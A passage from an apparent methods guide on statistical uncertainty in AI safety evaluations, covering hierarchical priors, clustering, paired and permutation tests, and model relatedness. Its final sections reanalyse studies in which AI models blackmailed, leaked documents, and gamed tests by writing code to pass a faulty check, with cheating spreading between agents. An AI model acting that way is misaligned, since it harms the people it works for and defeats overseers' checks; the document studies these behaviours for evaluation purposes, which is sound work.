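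*Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) used simulations to compare inverse-gamma priors with half-t priors, the family that includes the half-Cauchy. Half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation in most settings, but inverse-gamma priors generally gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

Related data can also help estimate variation. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted Bayesian logit-normal models to agent benchmarks. Nine of these benchmarks came from a leaderboard that used only two or three scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each. That was too few to estimate every kind of scaffold variation precisely, so they also fitted one joint model to all nine, which together had 13 scaffolds. They warn that where parts of the data share no models or scaffolds, a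 prior can still produce an estimate of the difference between them, but it cannot replace the missing evidence.

Similarly, a safety team could fit several behaviours together, so that the data on each behaviour help to estimate τ for the others. Gelman recommends this kind of model when a data set has several standard deviations to estimate. The model assumes that the behaviours vary across scenarios to a broadly similar degree, and the team would have to defend that assumption.

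### HiBayES and small data sets

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) made hierarchical models easier for AI evaluators to use. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, and was published with a software package. Its third version, from July 2025, still claims that the method gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Luettgau and colleagues say t-tests need about 20 to 30 data points per group.

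In the eight-step workflow, the analyst chooses a distribution for the outcome, specifies the model and its priors, simulates data from the priors, fits the model, checks the fit, adds more complex models, selects the best model and draws conclusions from it. According to the documentation of UK AISI's *HiBayES* package, analysts should also explore their data and propose candidate models before using the software.

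To fit a model, the software draws thousands of values from the posterior in four separate runs, called chains. If the chains give clearly different distributions, they have not converged and the results are unreliable. Comparing chains can't detect a bad prior, because all four draw from the same distorted posterior.

The claim about small data sets is reasonable when there are many groups. For example, Luettgau and colleagues analysed four language models on GAIA, which they describe as a low-data setting because each model attempted each task only ten times. But GAIA has 165 tasks, and the data set has 11,650 observations. So many tasks give good evidence about how much success rates vary between tasks, so the hierarchical model can sensibly use the other tasks to improve the estimate for each one.

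This example also supports using a beta-binomial distribution for AI agents. Models usually either passed all their attempts at a task or failed all of them, and the beta-binomial fitted the results better than a binomial. Safety scenarios often show a similar pattern, with rates near 0 or 100%.

A typical safety experiment has enough rollouts but too few scenarios. Partial pooling can't solve that problem, because the model has to estimate τ from the scenarios. The announcement of UK AISI's *HiBayES* says the framework can reduce the amount of data an evaluation needs. That may be true for attempts per task, but it doesn't justify writing fewer scenarios.

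*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* offers further evidence for using Bayesian hierarchical models. It compares them with naive intervals and two kinds of bootstrap, and finds that their estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap. This stability is useful but doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a strong prior also makes estimates stable, and an estimate that ignored the data entirely would never change.

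### Two domains and a tight prior

Another example in the HiBayES paper has very few groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The Bayesian model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% on coding (interval 44 to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (interval 83 to 85%).

Taking 1.96 ordinary standard errors either side of the accuracy gives 95% intervals of 44–50% for coding and 83–85% for reasoning, practically the same as the Bayesian result. Luettgau and colleagues warn that the standard errors are much narrower than the Bayesian intervals and could make readers overconfident, but this compares a single standard error with a 95% interval. Their objection to pooling all the answers is stronger, because the pooled accuracy of 78% mainly reflects the larger number of reasoning questions.

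The hierarchical model instead estimates an overall mean between the two domains. As a claim about domains in general, this mean rests on two observations, so a t interval for it has one degree of freedom and a multiplier of 12.7, and would extend 235 percentage points in each direction. A flat prior on the standard deviation between domains would not give a proper posterior. The precision of any useful interval for the overall mean therefore has to come from the prior.

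The example's prior on the standard deviation between domains is a half-normal with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation is below 0.2. Under this prior, two domains typically differ by about 0.14 in log-odds, or roughly three percentage points. The actual gap is 37 points, or 1.8 in log-odds, and the prior probability of a gap that large is less than one in a million.

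Two log-odds that lie 1.8 apart have a standard deviation of about 1.3. The prior lowers the most probable standard deviation to about 0.35. Fixing it at that value and using a flat prior for the overall mean would give an interval of 57–78%. With the same 8,025 answers, a half-normal prior with a scale of 1 would make the most probable standard deviation about 0.9 and the interval 37–89%.

The tight prior did little harm to the estimates for coding and reasoning themselves, because thousands of answers outweighed it, but it would matter a great deal with small data sets. If the model had answered 9 of 20 coding questions and 17 of 20 reasoning questions correctly, the same priors would move the estimates from 45% and 85% to about 63% and 65%. An analyst would conclude that the domains were almost equally hard, mainly because the prior pulled the estimates together. The priors in HiBayES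 are least safe to copy for small data sets, where Luettgau and colleagues most recommend the method.

They do advise analysts to state their priors openly and simulate from them before fitting the model. A simulation would have revealed the problem here, because two simulated domains would almost never have differed as much as coding and reasoning do.

### When one interval lies inside another

HiBayES also includes a rule for comparing two models. If their 95% intervals don't overlap, the models perform differently. If the intervals partly overlap, the result is inconclusive. If one lies entirely inside the other, the models perform equivalently. Luettgau and colleagues present this as an advantage over significance tests, which can't show that two models are the same.

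But an interval can contain another simply because it is wide. Suppose one model misbehaves in 50 of 100 rollouts and another in 2 of 3. With flat priors on both rates, the intervals are 40–60% and 19–93%, so the models count as equivalent under the rule. An untested model would also pass, because its interval under a flat prior is 2.5–97.5%, which contains the interval of almost any tested model.

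More data can also remove the evidence for equivalence. If the second model had misbehaved in 54 of 100 rollouts, its interval would be about 44–63%. This only partly overlaps with 40–60%, so the comparison would become inconclusive, even though the observed rates would be much closer. Two models with identical true rates and equally precise estimates would hardly ever count as equivalent, because chance nearly always shifts one interval slightly relative to the other.

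The rule can also go wrong with six scenarios. In the earlier comparison of two models, the second misbehaved five percentage points more often on average. With the prior proportional to 1/τ and intervals cut off at zero, the intervals for their average rates are 0–52% and 0–61%. The first interval lies inside the second, so the models would count as equivalent. But the second model was clearly worse on these six scenarios, by 1 to 9 points.

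Requiring that intervals not overlap is too strict a test for a difference. For two independent and equally precise estimates, it requires a gap of 3.9 standard errors, whereas an ordinary 5% test requires 2.8. It also does not account for the fact that both models faced the same scenarios.

It is better to calculate the posterior of the difference itself. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which tests whether evaluators can end an evaluation early without changing its conclusions, does this in its main analysis. It pairs each question's scores from the full and shortened runs and fits a model to the differences.

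To show equivalence, an evaluator also has to choose a margin in advance, below which a difference is too small to matter. Under the prior proportional to 1/τ, there is about a 47% probability that the two models' average rates over all scenarios differ by less than a margin of five points. This is weak evidence in either direction. Testing more scenarios would push the probability towards 0% or 100%, unless the true difference were exactly at the margin.

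### NIST's mixed models

NIST's report on evaluation statistics recommends the generalized linear mixed model, which is closely related to the logit-normal model. The mixed model gives each question its own difficulty on the log-odds scale and assumes that these difficulties come from a common distribution. An analyst can fit it with priors or by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter values that make the data most probable.

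NIST found, in real and simulated data, that a well-specified mixed model and plain averages give similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the model's intervals are narrower. The model can estimate the average more precisely if question difficulties follow the assumed curve, but its interval may be too narrow if they don't.

Mixed models also provide information that plain averages don't. NIST fitted one to GPQA-Diamond results from 22 language models and estimated that chemistry questions were harder for them than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties. An analyst can use such results to find faulty questions or check whether all questions plausibly belong to one population.

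These checks work because the benchmarks have many questions. With only six scenarios, an evaluator who gains precision by assuming that log-odds follow a normal curve has no good way to test that assumption. With few groups, maximum likelihood can also estimate τ as exactly zero even when scenarios differ, and the model then treats all rollouts as independent. Software that reports one best value of τ and calculates the other intervals as if that value were correct will also make those intervals too short. The main advantage of a Bayesian fit for small experiments is that it averages over all plausible values of τ.

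### Checks to run before reporting the interval

A prior predictive simulation shows what the priors imply. The analyst draws a mean and a τ from their priors, draws six scenario rates from the resulting population, and repeats this a thousand times without using the data. If most of the simulated experiments look absurd, the priors are wrong.

Priors that look vague often fail this check. In an example from Stan's *Hierarchical Logistic Regression*, the mean log-odds have a normal prior with a standard deviation of 100, which gives a 96% probability that the median rate is below 1% or above 99%. The example also shows that if the analyst doesn't specify a prior for a standard deviation, Stan silently uses a flat one. This is dangerous with only two or three scenarios.

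The prior can cause a similar problem in the beta-binomial version. BE/BI 103 b's *Implementation of a hierarchical model*, a page from a data analysis course, fits six experiments with a half-normal prior on κ whose scale is 1,000. A large κ means that the experiments hardly differ. At the prior's median κ of about 670, scenario rates averaging 24% would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. Observed rates from 0 to 70% would easily outweigh this prior with 100 rollouts per scenario, but with only five, the prior would probably make the model estimate nearly the same rate for all six scenarios.

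The analyst should fit the model with several priors on τ. On the log-odds scale, half-normals with scales of 0.5, 1 and 2 would cover a useful range, and a half-Cauchy would allow for surprisingly large variation. The analyst should choose these priors before seeing the results and publish the interval from each. If the intervals lead to different conclusions, the experiment has too few scenarios to settle the question, and reporting only the narrowest interval would hide this.

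A posterior predictive check tests whether the fitted model could have produced the observed data. The analyst simulates new sets of six scenarios from the posterior and compares them with the real set. In safety experiments, it is useful to compare the number of scenarios with no misbehaviour and the highest misbehaviour rate in any scenario, because a badly fitting model can still match the averages.

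If we simulate sets of scenarios from the beta-binomial population estimated earlier, about 64% of the sets contain at least one scenario with no misbehaviour in 100 rollouts, and about 42% contain one with a true rate of 70% or more. The real data are therefore not unusual for this population. A normal curve with a mean of 24% and a standard deviation of 26 points would give 18% of scenarios a rate below zero, which is impossible, but it can still give a reasonable interval for the average rate.

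The check is lenient because it tests the model on the same data used to fit it. It also can't distinguish between population distributions that both fit. With their parameters held at the estimates, the beta-binomial and logit-normal versions both predict that a new scenario's rate will lie between about 0 and 88%, and six scenarios are far too few to tell them apart.

Luettgau and colleagues compare models with WAIC, a score that estimates how well a model predicts new data. When the calculation uses each scenario's own estimated rate, the score estimates how well the model predicts new rollouts of the same scenarios. To test predictions for new scenarios, the analyst has to leave out each scenario in turn, refit the model to the others, and see where the left-out scenario's rate falls in the predicted range.

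## Comparing and generalising across a few models

Safety studies usually test several models. Researchers may conclude that one model misbehaves more than another, that a property such as size or training method predicts misbehaviour, or that language models in general show the same misbehaviour. Adding scenarios greatly improves the evidence about only the first claim, because the other two generalise across models and so depend on how many models were tested.

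The table shows this for six invented models. The assumed standard deviations are 15 percentage points for differences between models' average rates, 25 points for scenario effects shared by all models, and 10 points for each model's departures from those shared effects. The table leaves out rollout noise.

| Claim | Unit | Standard error, 6 scenarios | Standard error, 60 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
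| Model A differs from model B | Scenario | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Three models with a property differ from three without it | Model | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Language models in general do this in these scenarios | Model | 6.3 | 6.1 |

Ten times as many scenarios cut the standard error by two thirds for the comparison of two models, but by only 3% for the claims about a property and about models in general, because those claims are still based on six models.

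### Pairing two models by scenario

A model's rate in a scenario reflects the model's own average, the scenario's effect on all models, the model's particular reaction to that scenario, and rollout noise. When two models face the same scenario, subtracting one rate from the other removes the effect they share. If V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two models' scenario rates and C is their covariance, then

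variance of the difference = V₁ + V₂ − 2C

In the earlier comparison of two models on six scenarios, the rates had standard deviations of 26.4 and 30.9 points and a correlation of 0.95. If each model had been tested on a different set of six scenarios, the standard error of the five-point difference would have been 16.6 points. Pairing the results by scenario reduces it to 4.2 points. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 93 scenarios per model to get the same precision. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends paired analysis partly because the inference then rests on the sample of items rather than the small number of models. This works only if the claim is limited to the models tested.

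Comparing more pairs of models raises the chance of at least one false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19.2% of 2,000 simulated experiments. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, lowered this to 4.2%. A single test of whether the four models differed at all gave a false positive in 5.2% of experiments.

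With few scenarios, the correction may be impossible to pass. Comparing six pairs of models requires a p-value below 0.0083, which the sign-flip test can't reach with fewer than eight scenarios. Fourteen models form 91 pairs and would need at least 12 scenarios. An evaluator with six scenarios should therefore choose one comparison in advance.

### Relabelling the models

Suppose three models trained with a new method misbehave at average rates of 30, 35 and 40% over the six scenarios, and three trained without it misbehave at 11, 18 and 25%. The group averages differ by 17 percentage points. An analyst who treated all 3,600 rollouts as independent would put this difference almost 12 standard errors from zero.

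A permutation test treats each model as one unit. If the method makes no difference, the labels "with" and "without" are arbitrary, so the evaluator can reassign them in every possible way and count how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. There are 20 ways to choose three models out of six. The real labelling gives the largest possible difference, and swapping the two groups gives a difference of the same size in the opposite direction, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With three models in each group, the p-value cannot be smaller than this, however large the difference is.

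| Models with and without the property | Relabellings | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 2 and 4 | 15 | 0.067 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.100 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 1 and 19 | 20 | 0.050 |

When the groups are unequal in size, no relabelling swaps them exactly, so two models against four can reach a lower p-value than three against three. One model against five cannot reach a p-value below 1/6, which is the same problem as having a single treated cluster. For a graded property such as size, the evaluator can shuffle the order of the models instead. Four models have 24 possible orders, which gives a smallest p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, while five models can reach 0.017.

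An ordinary t-test on the six model averages gives a p-value of 0.027. The p-value can fall below 0.10 because the test also assumes that the rates in each group are normally distributed with equal variance. Three models per group are too few to check those assumptions.

Neither test shows that the training method caused the difference. Nobody assigned the method to models at random, and models trained with a new method are probably also newer and from different developers. Comparing models from the same family helps. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) studied 12 models, with a large advanced model, a smaller advanced one and a large older one from each of four families, and controlled for family when estimating the effects of scale and generation. Differences between developers then cancel, much as differences between scenarios do. But the comparison of large and small models still has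 only four pairs, so a sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.125, however many questions each model answers.

### Training seeds

Researchers who train their own models can create more units by changing the training seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Training the same recipe with two different seeds produces two models that differ only by chance.

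*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how grammatical generalisation transfers between languages, analysed 72 separately trained runs, with three seeds for each of 24 combinations of training conditions. The statistical model gave each run its own random shift, so that thousands of answers from one trained model would not count as thousands of independent tests of the training conditions.

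The training run is the right unit of analysis for a claim about what a training method does. Because researchers choose which runs use the method, comparing runs with and without it can also show causation. Five seeds with the method and five without it can give a p-value of 0.008. But varying the seed shows only how much results differ by chance within one training recipe, so the result may not hold for a different architecture, size or data set. Training with several seeds is also different from running a finished model several times, which involves no new training.

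### When every model meets every scenario

Most comparisons of models use a crossed design, in which every model faces every scenario. If the claim covers new models and new scenarios at once, both kinds of variation count. With M models and G scenarios, and again leaving out rollout noise,

variance of the overall average = (variance between models)/M + (variance between scenarios)/G + (variance of model-specific reactions)/(M × G)

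With the invented figures from the start of this section, six models and six scenarios give a standard error of 12.0 points. Increasing the number of scenarios to sixty, with the same six models, reduces it to 6.9, but adding more scenarios can't bring it below 6.1. Sixty models with six scenarios give 10.4.

Two-way clustering estimates this kind of uncertainty without a model of the correlations. It assumes only that two rollouts are independent if they share neither a model nor a scenario:

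variance = V(model) + V(scenario) − V(model and scenario)

Each term is a sandwich variance, with the residuals summed by model, by scenario, or by each combination of the two. The model term and the scenario term each count rollouts that share both a model and a scenario, so the formula subtracts them once.

The method needs many clusters in both dimensions. For the two models on six scenarios, which have an overall average of 26.5%, the three terms are 3, 111 and 58 in squared percentage points, before small-sample corrections. The variance is therefore 3 + 111 − 58 = 56, which gives a standard error of 7.5 points. Clustering by scenario alone gives 10.5, so allowing for more correlation has made the standard error smaller. The shrinkage of residuals that affects one-way clustering occurs here in both dimensions, and it is severe with two models. The formula can even produce a negative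 variance. MacKinnon and colleagues note that leaving out the subtracted term avoids this and is valid in large samples under some assumptions. Leaving it out here gives a standard error of 10.7 points, which is more sensible but still provides almost no information about a third model.

They also warn against confusing two-way clustering with clustering by each combination of model and scenario. Clustering by combination treats two models' results in the same scenario as independent, and here it gives a standard error of only 7.6 points.

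For regressions, *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) relays a suggestion to run the wild cluster bootstrap along the dimension with the fewest clusters, which in a safety experiment could be models or scenarios. Better methods are still being developed. *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering* (Hounyo and Lin, 2026) divides two-way clustered data into five cases and proposes a new bootstrap that covers four of them. In two of the five cases, the estimate is not normally distributed even in large samples.

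### Crossed random effects

The alternative is a mixed model with a random effect for each language model and another for each scenario. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how evenly language models perform across languages, fitted a mixed model to results from 7 language models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. It also included random effects for each pair of model and language, benchmark and language, and benchmark and model. It left out the three-way interaction because each combination of model, benchmark and language had only one observation, which made that effect impossible to separate from noise.

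Giving each model a random effect is not enough to make a result apply to other models. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and reanalysed the data with each model's baseline as a random effect, to treat the six as a sample from a broader population. Conversation memory changed the log-odds of one type of error by −1.80 (standard error 0.16, 1,728 trials). The paper acknowledges that six models give a very imprecise estimate of the variance between them. A more serious limitation is that the reanalysis lets models differ in how often they make the error but assumes that memory affects all of them equally. The standard error therefore omits variation between models in the effect of memory, which matters most for predicting that effect in a seventh model.

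A random slope lets the effect itself vary between models, but small panels often can't support one. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation, tried two specifications with model-specific effects. Both gave singular fits, where the software estimates some of the variation as exactly zero or perfectly correlated, so the paper reported the version in which only baselines vary. A t-test on one effect estimate per model is simpler and can't fail to converge.

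### Why more models cannot make up for few scenarios

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, consider psychology experiments in which a sample of participants responds to a sample of targets, such as faces or words. If the number of targets is fixed, adding participants increases statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect), but generally only up to a limit below 100%.

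In one of their examples, the two conditions use different faces and the effect to be detected is medium-sized, half a standard deviation. Suppose there are four faces per condition and differences between faces make up 30% of the total variance. Even with unlimited participants, variation between faces leaves the estimated effect with a standard error of √(4 × 0.3/8), or 0.39 standard deviations. Power is then about 19%, compared with about 70% for 16 faces per condition.

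The same limit applies when models take the place of participants and scenarios take the place of faces. If an evaluator includes a shutdown threat in four scenarios and leaves it out of four others, testing 50 models would not remove the limit. Conversely, when the property under study belongs to the models, a thousand scenarios can't make up for having only six models.

Judd and colleagues advise enlarging the smaller sample if both kinds of variation are about equally large, since adding ten units to a sample of ten helps much more than adding ten to a sample of 300. Researchers tend to enlarge the larger sample instead. One meta-analysis that Judd and colleagues cite found an average of 80 participants per study but only 12 targets.

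They also warn against treating targets as nested within participants, as if each participant had seen different ones, when everyone saw the same ones. Some published studies make this mistake. In a safety experiment, it would mean coding scenario 3 as a different scenario for each model. The analysis then ignores the variation that all models share, which can produce many false positives.

### Models that are related

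All of these methods assume that the models are independent. In 1889, Francis Galton objected to a similar assumption in comparisons between societies, because societies share customs through common history and exchange. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) describes how biologists and linguists later met the same problem with species and languages, and explains that tests which ignore shared descent overstate statistical significance.

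Language models share ancestry too. By the design effect formula, k related models give about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their misbehaviour rates. Five fine-tuned versions of one base model count as about 1.1 independent models if ρ is 0.9, 1.7 if it is 0.5 and 3.6 if it is 0.1.

Related models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and found that, when two models were both wrong, a shared developer raised their rate of agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture raised it by 7.6. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that the correlation between vision-language models' answers was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families, and calculated that its 17 models were equivalent to only 2.86 independent voters.

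That last figure would be too low a count of independent models in most safety experiments. Models from different developers also fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of radiology questions, 33 of 34 models chose a high-risk wrong answer to one question. A crossed analysis attributes such shared difficulty to the questions. The remaining concern for a claim about models is whether related models have similar average rates.

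The evidence is mixed on how much a model's developer or family affects its behaviour. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) measured how often AI agents sent misaligned emails. The average rates were 15.2% for five Anthropic models, 11.2% for three from OpenAI and 11.9% for four from Google. The standard deviation of these averages was 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 10 points between models from the same developer. If developers made no difference, chance alone would typically produce a standard deviation of about 5.5 points between the three averages. The data therefore show no sign of a developer effect, although three developers are too few to rule one out. Wind and colleagues found that model family accounted for 8 to 17% of the variation in accuracy and in two kinds of safety error, while deployment conditions, such as the evidence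 supplied with the question, accounted for 38 to 45%.

Evaluators can't assume that models from the same developer are independent or that they are nearly identical, so they should check whether a conclusion still holds when each developer counts as one data point. *TokEval* (2026), which evaluates the programs that split text into units for language models, averages each family to a single point before running a permutation test on its larger panel. Evaluators can also fit a mixed model with random effects for family and for model, as *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) does. With only three or four families, however, the estimate of variation between families will be very rough.

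Bootstrapping over runs can hide how few model lines a comparison rests on. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) reports that two models of the same line resemble each other more than models of different lines do. It explains that the interval around this result is narrow because the bootstrap resampled runs, although the comparison rests on only five lines with two models each. It therefore limits its conclusion to those five lines.

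Shared descent is sometimes an advantage. If a team fine-tunes one base model with and without a new safety method, everything the two versions inherited from the base cancels out in the comparison. To show that the method works on other base models, the team has to repeat the comparison on several of them and treat each base model as one observation.

Outsiders may not know which models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests that compare the weights of two models. The tests confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2. Such tests need the models' weights, which developers of most frontier models do not publish.

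### What population frontier models could represent

A claim about language models in general also needs a population, which could be every current model that meets some definition. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) came close to this for open models. It included 46 of them, nearly all those on Hugging Face that met its criteria for size, training and availability, plus 10 proprietary models. When a panel contains the whole population, such as every current frontier model, the choice of models adds no sampling error. Relatedness between the models doesn't matter either, because the evaluator is describing only these models and not inferring anything about others.

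But readers usually want to know about the next generation of models, and current models are not a random sample of those. Developers change their training methods and may train against a behaviour because an evaluation revealed it, and standard errors don't account for these changes. A middle course is to generalise to the models that today's developers might have produced with today's methods, which requires assuming that the tested models are exchangeable with them. This is the same kind of assumption as the one about handwritten scenarios, but it is harder to defend because the models differ in known ways such as size, developer and release date.

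Even if we treat the models tested as a random sample from a population of models, a few of them establish little about that population. If six independent models all show a behaviour, up to 39% of the population might not show it, at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for six clean scenarios. With 14 independent models, the limit is 19%. If the 14 come from six developers and models from the same developer always behave alike, they count as only six independent models, and the limit is 39% again.

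An average over models also gives a rarely used model as much weight as one with hundreds of millions of users. To estimate how often the public encounters a behaviour, the evaluator would need to weight models by use, and one or two models would then dominate the result.

### Error rates for panels of 11 to 20 models

Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models on cultural values and retested 11 of them in Russian. They warn that ranking models requires treating them as clusters, and that with 11 to 20 models, tests at the 5% level have false-positive rates of 8 to 12%.

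They did not measure these rates on language models. They cite the econometric literature on few clusters just before stating the rates, and the numbers match simulations by Cameron and colleagues. When the size of the errors in those simulations depended on the feature under test, the ordinary cluster-robust method gave 8.1% false positives with 20 clusters and 11.8% with 10. The rates depend on the data, since earlier simulations by Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan gave 5.8% with 20 clusters and 8.0% with 10.

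Both sets of simulations used the multiplier of 1.96, which accounts for much of the excess. For a plain average over 11 to 20 independent models with normally distributed rates, using 1.96 with an unbiased standard error would give 6.5 to 7.8% false positives, while the t multiplier would give 5%. The 8 to 12% range is therefore not inherent to panels of this size. *TokEval* clusters by tokenizer in some of its regressions but takes p-values from the normal curve, a choice that leads to this kind of inflation. The true rate could also be far above 12% if many of the models are related, because 20 models from five developers may behave more like five clusters.

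The warning also doesn't apply to a ranking of two particular models, because the claim is only about those two and its uncertainty comes from the test items. The number of models matters when researchers claim that larger models, or models from one country, score differently.

### Reporting each model separately

An evaluator with a few models can also choose not to generalise to a population of models. The evaluator then reports a separate rate and interval across scenarios for each model and states, for example, that four of the six models misbehaved in at least half of the scenarios.

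*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5 alone and a pooled test of three models. Opus 5 rejected 97.5% of 40 flawed engineering problems when the prompt stated the relevant limit, and 47.5% when the prompt contained a note instead. The two prompts led to different outcomes on 20 problems, always in the same direction, so the p-value is 2/2²⁰, or 0.0000019. This is very strong evidence about Opus 5 on problems of this kind, but no evidence about other models. The pooled test clusters by problem, so its result applies only to the three models tested.

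Reporting each model's results separately doesn't provide an estimate for an untested model or test whether size or training method matters. Partial pooling could also give more precise estimates when each model has little data. In the study of misaligned emails, the models' rates ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, but the paper calls its ranking descriptive because the number of emails per model ranged from 21 to 469.

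For a handful of frontier models, this still seems the best default. Deployment decisions usually concern a particular model, and a reader who wants to generalise can see how much the models differ and which of them share a developer. As with a fixed set of scenarios, claims in the title and abstract must then cover only the models tested.

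## Checking the uncertainty in a published safety experiment

A reader can use the same methods to check a published experiment. The data may support one of its claims well and another hardly at all, so it is best to check one claim at a time:

1. Write down the claim and what it covers: the tested scenarios or similar ones, the tested models or models in general.
2. Count the units for that claim. Rollouts are the unit only if the claim is limited to the tested scenarios and models.
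3. Find out what the researchers resampled or clustered, because their interval covers only that kind of variation.
4. Recalculate the interval from one average (or one difference) per scenario, using the t multiplier.
5. Leave out each scenario in turn, then each model, then each group of related scenarios or models.
6. Rewrite the claim so that it covers no more than the units support.

Many papers give only an overall rate p and the number of scenarios G, which is too little for step 4. A reader can still calculate an upper limit. If every scenario has the same number of rollouts, the standard error across scenarios is at most

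√(p(1 − p)/(G − 1))

The standard error reaches this maximum when the model always misbehaves in some scenarios and never in the others. In the six-scenario example, the maximum is 19 points and the actual standard error is 10.8. If a result is significant even with the maximum standard error, it is significant whatever the missing scenario rates are.

### Choosing a method and a cross-check

| Design | Primary method | Cross-check |
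|---|---|---|
| One scenario | Wilson interval, for that scenario only | Reworded versions of the prompt |
| One model's average over a few scenarios | t interval on scenario rates | Bayesian model with several priors on τ |
| Two conditions or two models in every scenario | t-test on the differences | Exact sign-flip test |
| Condition present in only some scenarios | Two-sample t-test on scenario rates | CR2 with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom |
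| Regression with a dozen or more clusters | Wild cluster bootstrap, null imposed | CR3 with the t multiplier |
| Median, ratio or time horizon | Jackknife over scenarios, t multiplier | Bootstrap over scenarios, stretched |
| Property of the models | Permutation of model labels | One average per developer |
| No misbehaviour at all | Upper limit from the number of scenarios | Upper limit from the number of rollouts, for the tested scenarios |

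Most of the cross-checks rely on different assumptions from the primary method. If the two lead to different conclusions, the researchers should report both.

### Sixteen models in a few office scenarios

Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment study estimated each rate from 100 samples, but used only a few written scenarios. These samples are enough to show that blackmail and espionage can occur, and that the model's goal affects its behavior in the espionage setting. Claude Opus 4 leaked documents in 84% of samples with one goal (Wilson interval 76–90%) and 2% with another (1–7%).

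The average over the eight goals is 34.5%, with a t interval from 10% to 59% if the goals are treated as independent. Leaving out one goal gives an average between 27% and 39%, depending on which goal is left out.

Comparisons between the 16 models are fairly precise for a single prompt. If two models have rates near 50%, a difference of about 14 points is significant at the 5% level. But 16 models form 120 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them raises the required difference to about 25 points. Even a large difference may not carry over to another prompt, since a small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate from 0 to 12%. Comparing Claude with other developers' models is harder still, because the prompts were tuned on two Claude models and may make Claude look worse than prompts tuned on another model would.

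We can't infer from the published rates how often any of these models would blackmail someone in office work generally. That would require many more scenarios, written without looking at the results.

### Twenty thousand agents on 20 programming problems

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents copy each other's cheating. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label that said whether the system had accepted the code.

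The abstract gives a sample of 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Two of the experiments had several rounds, and this total counts their agents again in every round. Counting each agent once gives about 12,400. One OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounts for 80% of the 20,111. The first experiment used 20 problems and the others used 17 or fewer, most often 14, with six agents per problem in each condition. The sample size for a claim about programming problems of this kind is therefore at most 20.

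The main effect is large enough that this hardly matters. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, with 78 agents per condition, six on each of 13 problems. About 60 more agents cheated, and each problem can account for at most six of them, so cheating must have increased on at least 10 of the 13 problems. The effect also appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open-weight models.

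Vaid estimates that seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119, with an interval from 72 to 197. This interval is probably too narrow for new problems, because the statistical model gives each problem its own baseline but uses the same effect for all of them. A second analysis, which let the effect vary between experiments and models, gave 63. It also dropped comparisons with no cheating under either condition, which excluded Claude Opus 5.5, the only frontier model that never cheated.

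The claim that cheating spreads through large networks has much less support. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, which provided 9,167 of the 20,111 observations, but used only two problems. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on the first problem, while no agent cheated in 3,055 observations on the second. The results section includes the second problem, but the abstract omits it. Because cheating spread on one of only two problems, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of problems on which it would spread is 1% to 99%. These results support only the claim that cheating spread on one problem and not on another.

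Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in the networks from 30% to 12%. Each figure comes from 764 agents in four networks. A permutation test comparing four networks with four others can't give a p-value below 0.029, and all eight networks worked on the same problem. The effect of warnings is more convincing in the team experiments, where a single warning in the chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84.

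Some of the smaller differences could come from a single problem. Removing the sentence that explained how acceptance worked left 68 of 84 agents cheating, while removing the labels left 74. The difference is six agents, and six agents worked on each problem, so the data don't show which change matters more.

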